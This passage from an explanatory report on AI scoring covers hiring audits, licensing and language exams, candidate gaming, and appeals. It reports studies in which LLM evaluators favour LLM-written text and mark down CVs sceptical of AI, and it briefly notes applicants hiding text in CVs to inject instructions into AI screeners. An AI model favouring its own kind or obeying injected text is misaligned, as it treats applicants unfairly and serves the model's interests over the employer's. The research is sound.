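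Missing information about applicants is an even more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Suppose software passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8, and the firm doesn't know the sex of another 50 applicants. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If it passed them all, the ratio would be 1.2. By this kind of worst-case calculation, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that it is extreme to assume all the unidentified applicants belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the identified ones, the figure fell to 28%.

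Employers also have much freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers software that an employer relies on exclusively, weighs more heavily than any other criterion or uses to overrule human judgment. Ruth's firm would be covered because it rejected 220 people on their ranking alone. A firm that told its recruiters to give the score and the CV equal weight could argue that it was exempt. As a result, when an employer has published no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, takes its title from this problem.

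In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. Few candidates would have known to complain, since they cannot see how the software scored other people.

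DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department as more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and better funded and staffed. But the article is about the department's enforcement in general, so it is weak evidence that audits of hiring software have improved.

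Federal policy is moving in the opposite direction. The EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, which appear to be the ones that contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency has also voted to propose that employers no longer report the demographics of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. New York's audits use the race and sex categories from those reports. The proposals would give employers less reason to collect the data that reveal adverse impact, though neither would by itself repeal the city's law or stop applicants from suing, as some have sued the software company Workday.

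## Can AI scores decide who gets a professional licence or language certificate?

An employer that interviews its top thirty applicants only needs an AI assessor to rank all applicants roughly correctly. A licensing body has to decide whether each candidate is good enough, and it applies the same cut score to everyone, however many pass.

A licensing body has a duty to the public as well as to candidates. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) develops the exam that most American states use to license lawyers. NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) says that the purpose of licensing is to protect the public, and that the exam's task is to measure minimum competence, the knowledge and skills a new lawyer needs to practise safely. A candidate who fails cannot practise, so the licensing body must be able to defend every result, including when a candidate fails by one mark.

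### Errors near the cut score

Ruth's 74, one mark short of the cut score, is only an estimate of her true level, meaning the average she would get over many equivalent versions of the test. The usual size of the error is the standard error of measurement:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If candidates' totals have a standard deviation of 10 marks and the test has a reliability of 0.9, the standard error is 10 × √0.1, or about 3.2 marks. Suppose Ruth's true level is 78, three marks above the cut score. She will fail if measurement error lowers her score by more than three marks, or 0.95 standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, that happens about 17% of the time.

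A candidate with a true level of 72 has the same 17% chance of passing by luck. With retakes, Ruth would fail twice in a row only about 3% of the time, while the weaker candidate would have a 53% chance of passing at least once in four attempts, even without learning anything in between. A body that allows unlimited retakes therefore protects good candidates from bad luck, but it also passes more weak candidates, which puts the public at some risk.

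More consistent marking would reduce only the part of the standard error that comes from marking. The rest comes from which questions appeared and how the candidate felt that day. A consistent bias can do more harm than random error. If an update made the AI assessor three marks harsher on the same answers, Ruth's risk of failing would rise from 17% to 50%, and the test's reliability could stay the same.

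Errors matter much less when a score is far from the cut score. A candidate whose true level is exactly 75 would score 85 or higher in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. A licensing body could therefore let a program pass the highest scorers and have people mark everyone else, as American medical examiners planned to do.

### Medicine

Automated scoring in American medical licensing began in 1999. In Step 3, the last exam in the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), candidates care for simulated patients on a computer by ordering tests and treatments. The patient's condition changes with the illness and the candidate's actions. Margolis and Clauser (2020) describe how the scoring changed from linear regression to rules.

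The regression worked like Page's for school essays. It used candidates' actions to predict physicians' ratings of a sample of performances. *Scoring a Performance-Based Assessment by Modeling the Judgments of Experts* tested this method on seven cases and found that it brought the program's scores substantially closer to the experts' ratings. The ratings were a weak point, because their reliability in live exams improved between 1999 and 2004 but stayed below the level in earlier trials.

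In rule-based scoring, experts decide in advance what a good performance contains. In an invented case of chest pain, for example, a candidate might need to order a heart tracing within ten minutes to get full marks, and might lose marks for a risky and unnecessary procedure. The program then scores each performance without a physician marking it, and the result counts towards a total that also includes multiple-choice questions.

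Free text is harder to score than a list of actions. From 2004 to 2020, candidates for an American medical licence also took Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which they saw twelve actors playing patients for up to 15 minutes each. After each encounter, they had ten minutes to write a patient note with their findings, possible diagnoses and recommended tests. More than 100 physicians marked about 330,000 of these notes a year, according to *Automated Scoring of Clinical Patient Notes* (Yaneva, Suen and colleagues, 2024). The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) built a program called INCITE to do some of the marking.

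For each case, a committee of physicians listed 10 to 20 facts that a competent note should contain, such as "nocturnal cough". INCITE looks for the exact phrase, then for near matches that allow for typing errors, and then for other wordings that physicians had found in earlier notes, such as "wakes up at night coughing". To measure how near a match is, it counts the letters it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one phrase into the other:

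ratio = (combined length − changes) / combined length

Harik, Mee and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Clinical Skills*, explain that INCITE demands a closer match for short phrases than for long ones. "Nocturnal cougf" needs one change to become "nocturnal cough". Subtracting that change from the 30 characters in the two phrases and dividing by 30 gives a similarity ratio of 0.97. "Contusion" (a bruise) and "concussion" (a brain injury) are two changes apart and have 19 characters between them, which gives 0.89. A threshold low enough to catch many long paraphrases would count these two words as a match. A last step compares the words regardless of their order.

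INCITE then turns the facts it has found into a score. *“Cephalgia” or “migraine”?* (Runyon, Harik and Barone, 2022) describes a regression in which each fact adds a fixed amount to the score, estimated from physicians' past marks. For the diagnoses, the program gives each note the average mark that physicians had given to notes with the same pattern, such as an implausible diagnosis listed ahead of the expected one. Runyon and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex model might predict physicians' marks better, but they chose regression because it let NBME trace a difference in scores to particular words in the notes.

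Harik and colleagues tested INCITE on 18 cases, using five notes per case that two annotators had marked up. On average, it found about 89% of the facts that were in the notes, and about 95% of the facts it gave credit for were really there. The imbalance was deliberate, because a missed fact would only send a good candidate's notes to a physician, whereas credit for a fact that wasn't there could lead to a licence for someone who should have failed.

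A candidate whose total was well above the cut score would pass on the machine score alone. Physicians would mark everyone else's notes, so INCITE could not fail anyone. Runyon and colleagues report that in NBME's simulations it could have passed nearly 75% of candidates without a wrong decision, meaning one that differed from the decision the physicians' marks would have produced. The plan, however, was to spare physicians only about half of the notes. These figures are impressive for that use, but they come from NBME, which built the program.

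INCITE was never used to decide a real exam result. ECFMG's *Computer-Assisted Scoring Coming to Step 2 CS* (2019) announced that automated scoring would start that October, and Yaneva and colleagues later called the program "operationally used". But Harik and colleagues, who give the most specific account, write that the launch was days away when the pandemic ended the exam in 2020. The 2019 announcement describes a different plan, in which physicians would mark notes from the lower half and their marks would be averaged with the machine's. Under that plan, a harsh machine score could have helped to fail someone.

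Newer language models find far more of the facts in patient notes. On 178 cases, Yaneva and colleagues compared INCITE with DeBERTa, a language model they had trained further on such notes. INCITE found 64% of the facts and DeBERTa found 95%, about as many as human annotators. About 95% of the facts that each program credited were correct, so the facts INCITE missed would mostly have created extra work for physicians. All these tests measure whether a program can find the facts that the physicians on the committee had already decided mattered.

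Marks given by physicians are not always a good standard for a program to copy. Harik and colleagues cite a study of essays in which medical students justified a diagnosis. Teachers agreed so little on the marks that reliability ranged from only 0.13 to 0.33. Trained assistants had to mark the essays again before the researchers could use them to train a program.

### Law, architecture and accountancy

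The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) has been more cautious. Scheer (2025), in *AI and the Bar Exam*, writes that NCBE had not used AI to score a live exam or to produce live questions. It had piloted some questions written by AI and people together, but the results did not count. Before using AI for either purpose, NCBE would give the states at least a year's notice and explain what the AI would and would not do. It was also studying AI-supported scoring of written answers, under a rule that experts must "review, validate, and control" every process that uses AI.

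The notice period is a firm promise because anyone can check whether NCBE kept it. The rule about control is vaguer. It would clearly rule out an unsupervised program, but experts could "control" scoring by approving the program and checking a sample of its marks, without reading the answers of a candidate who failed by one point. Scheer also writes, as a statement of principle, that professional judgment "simply cannot be automated", but NCBE could find in its own research that a program agrees with graders as well as they agree with one another.

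NCBE has chosen more human marking for its new exam. Its 2026 report describes large-scale independent double grading, with a procedure for resolving disagreements. The report supports the recommended range of pass marks with expert judgment, comparisons with the old exam and data on outcomes across states.

AI can affect a licensing exam without scoring it, as happened in California. For its February 2025 exam, the State Bar of California replaced multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) with ones it had commissioned. Many candidates had technical problems during the exam. In April the State Bar disclosed that a contractor had used AI to help draft 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions. The contractor also advised the State Bar on the exam's statistical quality, so it helped check its own work. The state's Supreme Court, which oversees admission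 to the profession, said it had not known about the AI questions. It approved a lower pass mark because of the exam's problems and ordered the State Bar to return to NCBE's questions for the July exam.

There is little reason to think the AI questions caused most of the trouble, which began with software that crashed and froze. But a flawed question can push a candidate below the cut score, as a marking error can, and if the answer key is wrong, even an accurate scoring program will give credit for the wrong answer. Under NCBE's rule, states would have known about the AI questions a year before the exam.

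Two other professions used automated scoring long before LLMs. From 1997 to 2018, the American architects' exam included design problems that candidates solved by drawing on a computer, for example by placing buildings and parking on a site. A program checked the drawings against the requirements. Until 2024, the exam for certified public accountants included short business letters and memos, and a program marked most of them. Human graders re-marked the writing when a candidate's total was close to the pass mark.

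Both exams limited what the program had to judge. A requirement that a building stand a certain distance from a boundary is easy to write as a rule, and the memos were a small part of the accountants' exam. Neither exam is much of a precedent for asking an LLM whether a lawyer's advice is sound, because that question has no complete list of right answers.

### Language certificates

Language testing has gone furthest in using programs to decide results. A visa, a university place or a nurse's registration can depend on a language certificate, though the certificate is not a licence to practise.

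One of the early systems was the Versant Spanish Test, which the US government commissioned to screen people for work that requires spoken Spanish. During a phone call of about 15 minutes, candidates repeat sentences, give opposites and answer short questions, while speech recognition software measures features such as vocabulary, pronunciation and fluency. In *Speech Analysis in Assessment*, Bernstein and Cheng (2023) report a correlation of 0.92 between its scores and those from a much longer interview with two certified examiners. When certified examiners judged recordings of the same people, their ratings had correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 with the interview scores.

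The program was therefore about as good as expert listeners at predicting the interview result. But only 37 people took that interview, and correlations tend to be high when a sample runs from near-beginners to fluent speakers. Such correlations are less informative about two candidates on either side of a cut score. The test's reliability is 0.97, compared with 0.9 in Ruth's example, but its scores are more spread out, so its standard error is still 2.6 points. A candidate whose true level was three points above a cut score would fail about 12% of the time.

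Pearson extended this scoring method to PTE Academic, a test of English for study and migration. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, cite the test as an example of automated essay scoring without human raters. Their source is a 2019 Pearson document, so this may have changed. The Duolingo English Test also scores speaking and writing automatically. People review recordings of each session for cheating but do not mark the answers. By contrast, Wilkens and colleagues list TOEFL and the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, among the exams that combine a program with human raters.

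Wilkens and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of automated scoring for a language certificate. They studied the TCF, a French exam with versions for citizenship, residence and immigration to Canada. Two people mark each candidate's writing on a six-level scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-expert), and a third joins them if they differ by more than one level. The researchers trained eight models on 27,683 essays. The two raters had agreed on the level of only 51% of these, so agreement with a single rater would have been a weak test of the models.

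They therefore also used 961 essays, each marked by 9 to 55 raters, and took the raters' combined judgment as the right answer. The table compares two raters picked at random for each essay with the best model, which combines a French language model with features such as spelling errors and sentence structure.

| | Exact level | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 67% | 99% |
| First rater | 59% | 96% |
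| Second rater | 65% | 96% |

This is better evidence than most studies of essay marking, because the standard is more reliable than any single marker. The raters had a slight advantage, since their own marks helped to set the standard. The other designs in the main comparison gave the exact level for 63% or 64% of essays, so they were not clearly more accurate than the second rater.

But the TCF never relies on one rater. A pair of raters, with a third for large disagreements, would come closer to the combined judgment than either rater alone. The study does not report how close, so it cannot show that the model would do better than the procedure it might replace. The best model was also one level off on about 32% of essays, and an applicant who needs B2 fails with a B1. The final result combines three pieces of writing, which should cancel some of these errors but not ones that affect all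 three.

In one such error, the model gave A1 to some essays that human raters had placed at B1, two levels higher, because they contained many misspellings. One writer had put "mont sanc" for "mon sac" (my bag). Another had typed "è" in place of "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A French reader could still follow the text easily. Wilkens and colleagues found no bias by gender or habitual language in the 961 essays, but averages for such groups could hide bias against people who speak French well and learned it mostly by ear.

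France Éducation International, which runs the TCF, has started to use an automated scoring engine together with its human raters. The evidence supports this arrangement, since people can spot off-topic answers that the model misses. The engine would be less useful for settling disputes between raters, because the essays that all the main models got wrong also tended to divide the raters.

### Do higher scores mean safer practice?

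All these comparisons use human marks as the standard. A licence is meant to protect the public, so it matters more whether people with higher scores go on to practise more safely.

The best evidence comes from the medical exam. *An Examination of the Associations Among USMLE Step 3 Scores and Likelihood* (2022) examined whether 275,392 physicians who had passed Step 3 between 2000 and 2017 later received disciplinary action from a state medical board, adjusting for specialty, state and scores on the earlier exams. Physicians whose total score was one standard deviation higher had 23% lower odds of disciplinary action. The same difference was associated with 17% lower odds for the multiple-choice questions alone and 11% lower odds for the machine-scored case simulations.

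Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 physicians with an average score eventually face disciplinary action. The number would be about 18 among those who scored one standard deviation higher on the simulations, and 15 or 16 among those who scored one standard deviation higher overall. These differences are small for any one physician but would add up across a profession, and the scores predicted discipline even after adjustment for earlier exams. The simulations seem to measure something relevant to practice, though they predicted discipline less well than the cheaper multiple-choice questions.

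The study cannot show that the cut score is in the right place, because everyone in it had passed and nobody knows how those who failed would have practised. Disciplinary action is also an imperfect measure of clinical skill, since medical boards discipline physicians for misconduct that has little to do with it, and many clinical mistakes never reach a board.

The study also does not test automated scoring itself, because it does not compare the program's scores with physicians' scores for the same simulations. It therefore does not show whether the program missed a pattern of carelessness that physicians would have marked down. NBME could investigate by having physicians mark a sample of old simulations and checking whether their scores or the program's better predict later discipline. The sample would need to include many thousands of simulations, because discipline is rare.

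There is less evidence of this kind for language certificates. The Versant researchers compared the test's scores with interviews, which are at least a separate sample of a person's speech. Wilkens and colleagues made no comparison with independent measures because they had no such scores for the TCF candidates. Their study therefore shows how well a program reproduces experts' judgments of an essay, but not whether a nurse with a B2 certificate will understand a patient.

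## How do candidates adapt to AI assessors, and what happens to the scores?

Candidates who expect a program to judge them can change what they submit. Before applying to the accounting firm, Ruth could take a course in tax law, which would make her a better accountant and raise her score. She could describe herself as logical and precise because she thinks a program will give her a higher score for those traits. She could have an LLM write her cover letter, or claim a qualification she doesn't have.

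The false qualification is plainly gaming, but the letter written by the LLM is harder to classify. If the LLM makes a clumsy account of real experience clearer, Ruth's score may become more accurate. If the firm's accountants use LLMs to write to clients, her skill with one is part of what the firm wants. But if the LLM supplies an understanding of the firm's work that Ruth lacks, her score reflects the LLM's abilities instead of her own.

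People were deceiving scoring programs before LLMs existed. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL Generator, which turned up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Commercial scoring programs gave some of these essays high marks, probably for their long words and complicated sentences. ETS later developed a check to flag such essays. Some applicants now add invisible text to their CVs for machines to read, according to *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026).

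### What an employer learns from a cover letter

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an act can reveal ability even if the act itself is of no use to the employer. His example was education, but the reasoning also applies to cover letters. Suppose an interview is worth four hours of effort to any applicant. A letter tailored to the job takes an able applicant two hours and anyone else six, perhaps because they have to look up what the job involves. If the firm interviews only people who send a tailored letter, able applicants will write one, since they spend two hours to gain something worth four. The others won't spend six. The letter therefore separates the two groups as long as

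cost to able applicants < value of an interview < cost to others

If AI halved the time it takes to write a tailored letter, from two hours to one for able applicants and from six to three for the rest, everyone would write one. The firm could respond by asking for twice as much writing, which would restore the original times. But if AI cuts the time to five minutes for both groups, asking for more writing doesn't help, because the extra work takes everyone equally little time. Suppose 50 of the 250 applicants are able. A tailored letter used to mean that its sender was certainly one of them. Now every applicant sends one, so a given sender has a 20% chance of being able, the same as an applicant picked at random.

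Real letters never separated applicants this neatly, and they also show interest in the job, as Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* points out. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can either make applicants look more alike or reveal differences in skill more clearly, depending on the conditions. Letters could become more informative if able applicants get much better ones out of an LLM than others do, for example because they know which of their projects to mention.

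### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Cover letters lost much of their value in one large market. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert had an LLM score the proposals out of 18, mainly for how closely they engaged with the job, and deducted marks for text copied from an applicant's earlier proposal.

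Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average price was $149. Employers had good reason to value better proposals, because applicants who spent longer on their proposals got higher scores, and each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating.

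After March 2024 employers valued the same improvement in a proposal at only about $15, and the score no longer predicted five-star work. This period had fewer hires to analyse, but enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the old one. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher.

Galdin and Silbert then used the data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, partly because abler workers tend to charge more, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers know little besides price. The effect may be smaller in ordinary hiring, where employers usually hold interviews. On Freelancer.com, a worker's visible record explained only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability.

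Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5 million letters from the same platform around the launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job description and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 51%, even though the tool wrote only 17% of the letters after its launch. Some of the fall may be due to GPT-4, which came out a month earlier. The weakest writers gained the most from the tool. Employers also began to rely slightly more on past reviews, which are harder to fake but which newcomers don't have. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of hiring or of completed jobs.

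Most applicants sent the AI's draft with little or no editing. The same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer on a draft. Each standard deviation of editing time was associated with an increase of about half the average offer rate. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not have caused the difference, but the pattern suggests that some of an applicant's effort is still visible in the application.

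Better letters do not always lead to more interviews. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that LLMs improved letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using LLMs, they gave more weight to good letters that applicants had written themselves.

### LLMs that judge LLM-written applications

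If the employer also uses an LLM, it may favour text like its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 CVs that people had written before LLMs were common. An LLM wrote a new opening summary for each CV after reading everything except the original summary. The same LLM then chose the stronger of the two summaries without seeing the rest of the CV. The main models, all old by late-2026 standards, were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B.

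Xu and colleagues measured preference as a difference between two probabilities:

preference = P(model chooses its own summary) − P(model chooses the human one)

After adjustment for length, tone and other features of the writing, the five largest models' preference for their own versions was between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own version about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Some of this preference could still reflect better writing, because no list of features fully captures quality. But when human judges preferred the human version, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own.

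"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name for the result, since GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own when comparing the two. At least part of the preference seems to be for a style that LLMs share.

Xu and colleagues simulated hiring shortlists in 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. In every run, they entered five candidates twice, once with a human-written summary and once with an LLM-written one, and asked the model to pick four of the ten entries. Candidates with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, and the gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. These figures may be percentage points rather than relative increases, because the paper uses "more likely" that way elsewhere.

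Xu and colleagues also tested two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the preference from 79% to 30% for Llama, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek. Having each model vote with two much smaller ones cut the preference to between 23% and 30%. This is less impressive than it looks, because two random voters would have cut GPT-4o's preference to 41%. The test did not measure whether the panel could still recognise the better candidate, which an employer would need to know.

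Tests on newer models suggest that self-preference is small when the evaluator is given the whole application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven LLMs write letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When they were given the CV and the letter together, DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the strongest self-preference, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. By comparison, when the models were given only CVs, they scored the better-matched half of the candidates 2.25 points higher than the other half.

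These results are more consistent with Xu and colleagues' than they seem. If two summaries describe the same person and the model has to choose one, even a slight preference can decide the choice almost every time. With real applicants, differences in experience usually outweigh that preference. The new study included no letters written by people, so it cannot show whether the newer models still favour LLM text over human text.

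The choice of writing tool could still matter to candidates near a cut-off. In the worst case that Pagan and colleagues tested, the 25 better-matched candidates all used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, and the other 25 all used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the better-matched candidates lost their place in the top half because of the difference in tools. Another two or so would have lost it even if everyone had used the same tool. Pagan and colleagues worry that this penalises people who can't pay for a better model, although many companies offer free versions of their models. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* found that changes of style alone altered many decisions, so such effects can occur even when nobody is trying to game the system.

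### Candidates who think a machine is judging them

Candidates also change how they describe themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People who believed an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

One of the studies included a group of people who were not being assessed and asked them to describe how they approach tasks. They averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.60 among people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI.

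Most of the studies relied on such self-descriptions, but in some the participants had something to gain. In one, 1,789 people applied to join a pool of research participants by ranking eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, according to how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical traits showed a real but small shift, from a median sum of 18 with a human assessor, the sum an even mix would give, to 16 with an algorithm.

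People seem to shift because of what they believe machines value. The shift disappeared and even reversed slightly when participants first had to write down why an algorithm might be able to judge emotion and intuition. It shrank but remained when they were told that an AI would do the first assessment and a human would make the final decision.

Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6 for analytical thinking, 27% of participants would be accepted with an AI assessor but not with a human one. That figure probably overstates the effect, because people's answers to the same question vary from day to day, so some would have passed the threshold anyway. The researchers also did not test whether the extra emphasis on analysis earned higher scores from an actual AI or led to worse hires.

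Candidates can be right about what will raise their score with an AI assessor. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), most of the LLMs tested rated CVs that expressed scepticism about AI below otherwise matching ones, even though the scepticism was professional and constructive. An applicant who hides such doubts may get a higher score without being any better at the job.

People can also work differently when they expect an AI to judge them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30%. They told some participants that ChatGPT would judge the captions and others that a graduate would. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, but spent less time on each. For a given length, their captions scored 0.12 to 0.21 standard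 deviations lower, whether people or an LLM graded them.

The ChatGPT group also used outside tools in roughly 20% of cases, compared with 10%, an estimate based mainly on pasted text. Captions written with such help tended to be better, so tool use does not explain the lower quality. Participants may have expected a machine to reward length and miss carelessness.

### A hiring trial in Ghana

Most of these studies change what either candidates or assessors do. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) describes a randomised trial in real hiring, where many applicants were using LLMs and the employer was trying one too. A Ghanaian charity was recruiting graduates to teach in poor rural schools for two years. Applicants answered six essay questions, each marked from 1 to 5, and needed a total of 18 to be invited to a day of interviews, group work and mock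 teaching. The trial randomly assigned 697 applicants to have their essays marked by people, by people who saw GPT-4's suggested marks, or by GPT-4 alone. The assessors on the interview day did not know who had marked the essays.

| | People only | People with AI advice | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 194 | 328 | 175 |
| Passed the essay stage | 59.3% | 66.2% | 92.6% |
| Attended the interview day | 28.4% | 32.9% | 48.0% |
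| Received an offer | 20.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% |
| Accepted the job | 14.9% | 16.5% | 26.3% |

After statistical adjustments, marking by AI alone raised hiring by 11 percentage points, or 73%. The main reason is probably that GPT-4 passed nearly everyone. The charity leaves posts empty if it can't find enough good candidates, so a larger pool led to more hires. An employer with three good applicants for every job would gain much less.

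But the human markers do not seem to have gained much by being stricter. Of the people they passed who attended the interview day, 73% received an offer, compared with 81% of those GPT-4 passed. If the markers had been good at removing weak applicants, their group should have done better than GPT-4's, which was almost unfiltered. When the comparison was limited to roughly the top 50 in each group, 49% of GPT-4's choices received offers and 32% of the human markers' did, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 points.

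A detection program classified 45% of the essays as LLM-written, and 60% of applicants had at least one such essay. The program had flagged none of the previous year's essays, which applicants wrote before ChatGPT, so it probably mislabeled few human-written essays. Both GPT-4 and the human markers gave the LLM-written essays higher marks on average, but the human markers became less generous as they read more of them.

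This growing suspicion does not seem to have helped the charity. When only people marked the essays, 20% of applicants with fully LLM-written applications received offers, compared with 21% of the rest. Using an LLM was therefore a poor guide to who would do well on the day. Markers who received advice from GPT-4 rejected it in 81% of the cases where it differed from their first mark, and more often for LLM-written essays. Among the applicants these markers assessed, only 16% of those with LLM-written applications received offers, compared with 29% of the others.

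The trial does not show that LLM-written essays are as informative as essays written before LLMs, since every applicant had access to LLMs. It also measured success by offers and acceptances, not by how well people taught.

### Getting the information back

An employer can replace the letter with a task that AI doesn't make easy. Someone who can't prepare accounts won't pass a supervised accounting test with five minutes' effort. The test also measures a skill the firm needs, whereas a letter helps identify able people only if they find it easier to write. In the earlier comparison of selection methods, structured interviews and job knowledge tests predicted performance best, with work samples not far behind. But most of that evidence predates LLMs, and it is a fair guide now only if candidates still do the work themselves.

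Supervised assessment takes a lot of time, much of it the applicants'. Half-hour interviews with all 250 applicants would take Ruth's firm 125 hours. An hour-long test in ten groups of 25 would take ten hours of supervision, plus rooms and marking. If each applicant spent three hours travelling and sitting the test, they would spend 750 hours in total, and nearly all would get nothing for it. Marking need not add much to the firm's costs. In Almog and colleagues' experiment, grading all the captions cost $6,480 with people and $11.67 with AI, not counting the day spent writing the program.

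Every extra step also excludes people who could do the job. In Ghana, the charity invited 494 people to the interview day and 247 came. Awuah and colleagues link the low turnout to fixed dates and short notice. People with jobs, children or a long journey are likely to find attending hardest. Remote interviews avoid the journey, but in the American experiment described earlier, live online interviews still put off some applicants and recorded ones put off more than half. Employers can save money by relying on past reviews or degrees from famous universities instead, but this shuts out newcomers.

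The most direct evidence that live questions recover information about candidates comes from the AI interviews for software jobs, in which about a fifth of candidates could not demonstrate a required skill they had listed. But an unsupervised interview offers less protection if candidates can read out an LLM's answers, and they can also use an LLM to complete a work sample at home, just as they can to write a letter.

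For jobs that involve using AI, an employer could let candidates use it in a work sample and then ask them to explain or correct the result. An accounting candidate, for example, might get an hour to find three errors in a set of accounts drafted by an LLM. This tests a skill the firm will pay for, and candidates have less reason to hide their use of AI.

Detection software is cheaper, but even a reliable detector identifies only who used an LLM. In the Ghanaian results, those applicants were about as likely as the others to receive an offer when only people marked the essays.

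None of these studies randomly assigned applicants to take the same test with or without supervision, which would show how much more informative supervised scores are. A firm could let everyone take the test at home, then repeat a few questions in person with the thirty who reach the interview, which would be cheaper than supervising everyone. A large drop in someone's score would suggest that they had help the first time. The repeat would protect the firm from hiring that person, but it wouldn't help an honest applicant who ranked 31st and had already missed the interview.

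## Can a candidate learn the reasons for an AI score and get it corrected?

Suppose the software at Ruth's firm misread another applicant's four years of bookkeeping as four months, so the applicant ranked 31st instead of 12th and got a rejection email. To have the mistake corrected, she would first need notice that a program had scored her. She would then need access to her score and the data behind it, so she could find the error. She would also need an explanation of what lowered the score and a review by someone with the power to change the result. Finally, she would need a remedy, because if the firm has already held all thirty interviews, a corrected score won't help her unless the firm adds another interview.

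Contestability is a candidate's practical ability to get through all five steps. A right to human review does little for candidates who don't know that a score exists, and even a full explanation won't help them much if nobody can act on it. Exam candidates can often get through most of the steps, but many job applicants can't take the first step.

### Challenging an exam mark

Candidates in England's school exams can already do most of this. They know that a person marked their work, and they can get a copy of their script and have another examiner review the marking. The reviewer may correct an error but may not replace one reasonable judgement with another. *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*, from the exams regulator Ofqual, reports challenges to 58,830 AS and A-level grades from summer 2025. Reviews changed 14,150 of them, or 24.1%, nearly all upwards.

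A school that is still dissatisfied can appeal. *Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project qualifications* reports that 2,170 grades were challenged at appeal in 2024–25 and 720 of them changed. These figures show that a candidate who complains has a real chance of a correction, though, like those for the re-marks in Texas, they aren't error rates. The correction also has to come in time. JCQ's *Post results*, guidance from the exam boards' joint body, advises candidates to tell their chosen university about a review, since the university may hold their place.

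Ofqual wrote to all exam boards in September 2023 to say that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules. In a policy paper, Ofqual (2024) explained that the rules require human judgement, and that AI marks could be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the relevant definition, in which an assessor is "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Boards may still use AI to check human marks. The policy paper doesn't count a program as AI if it can't depart from a marking grid that experts set.

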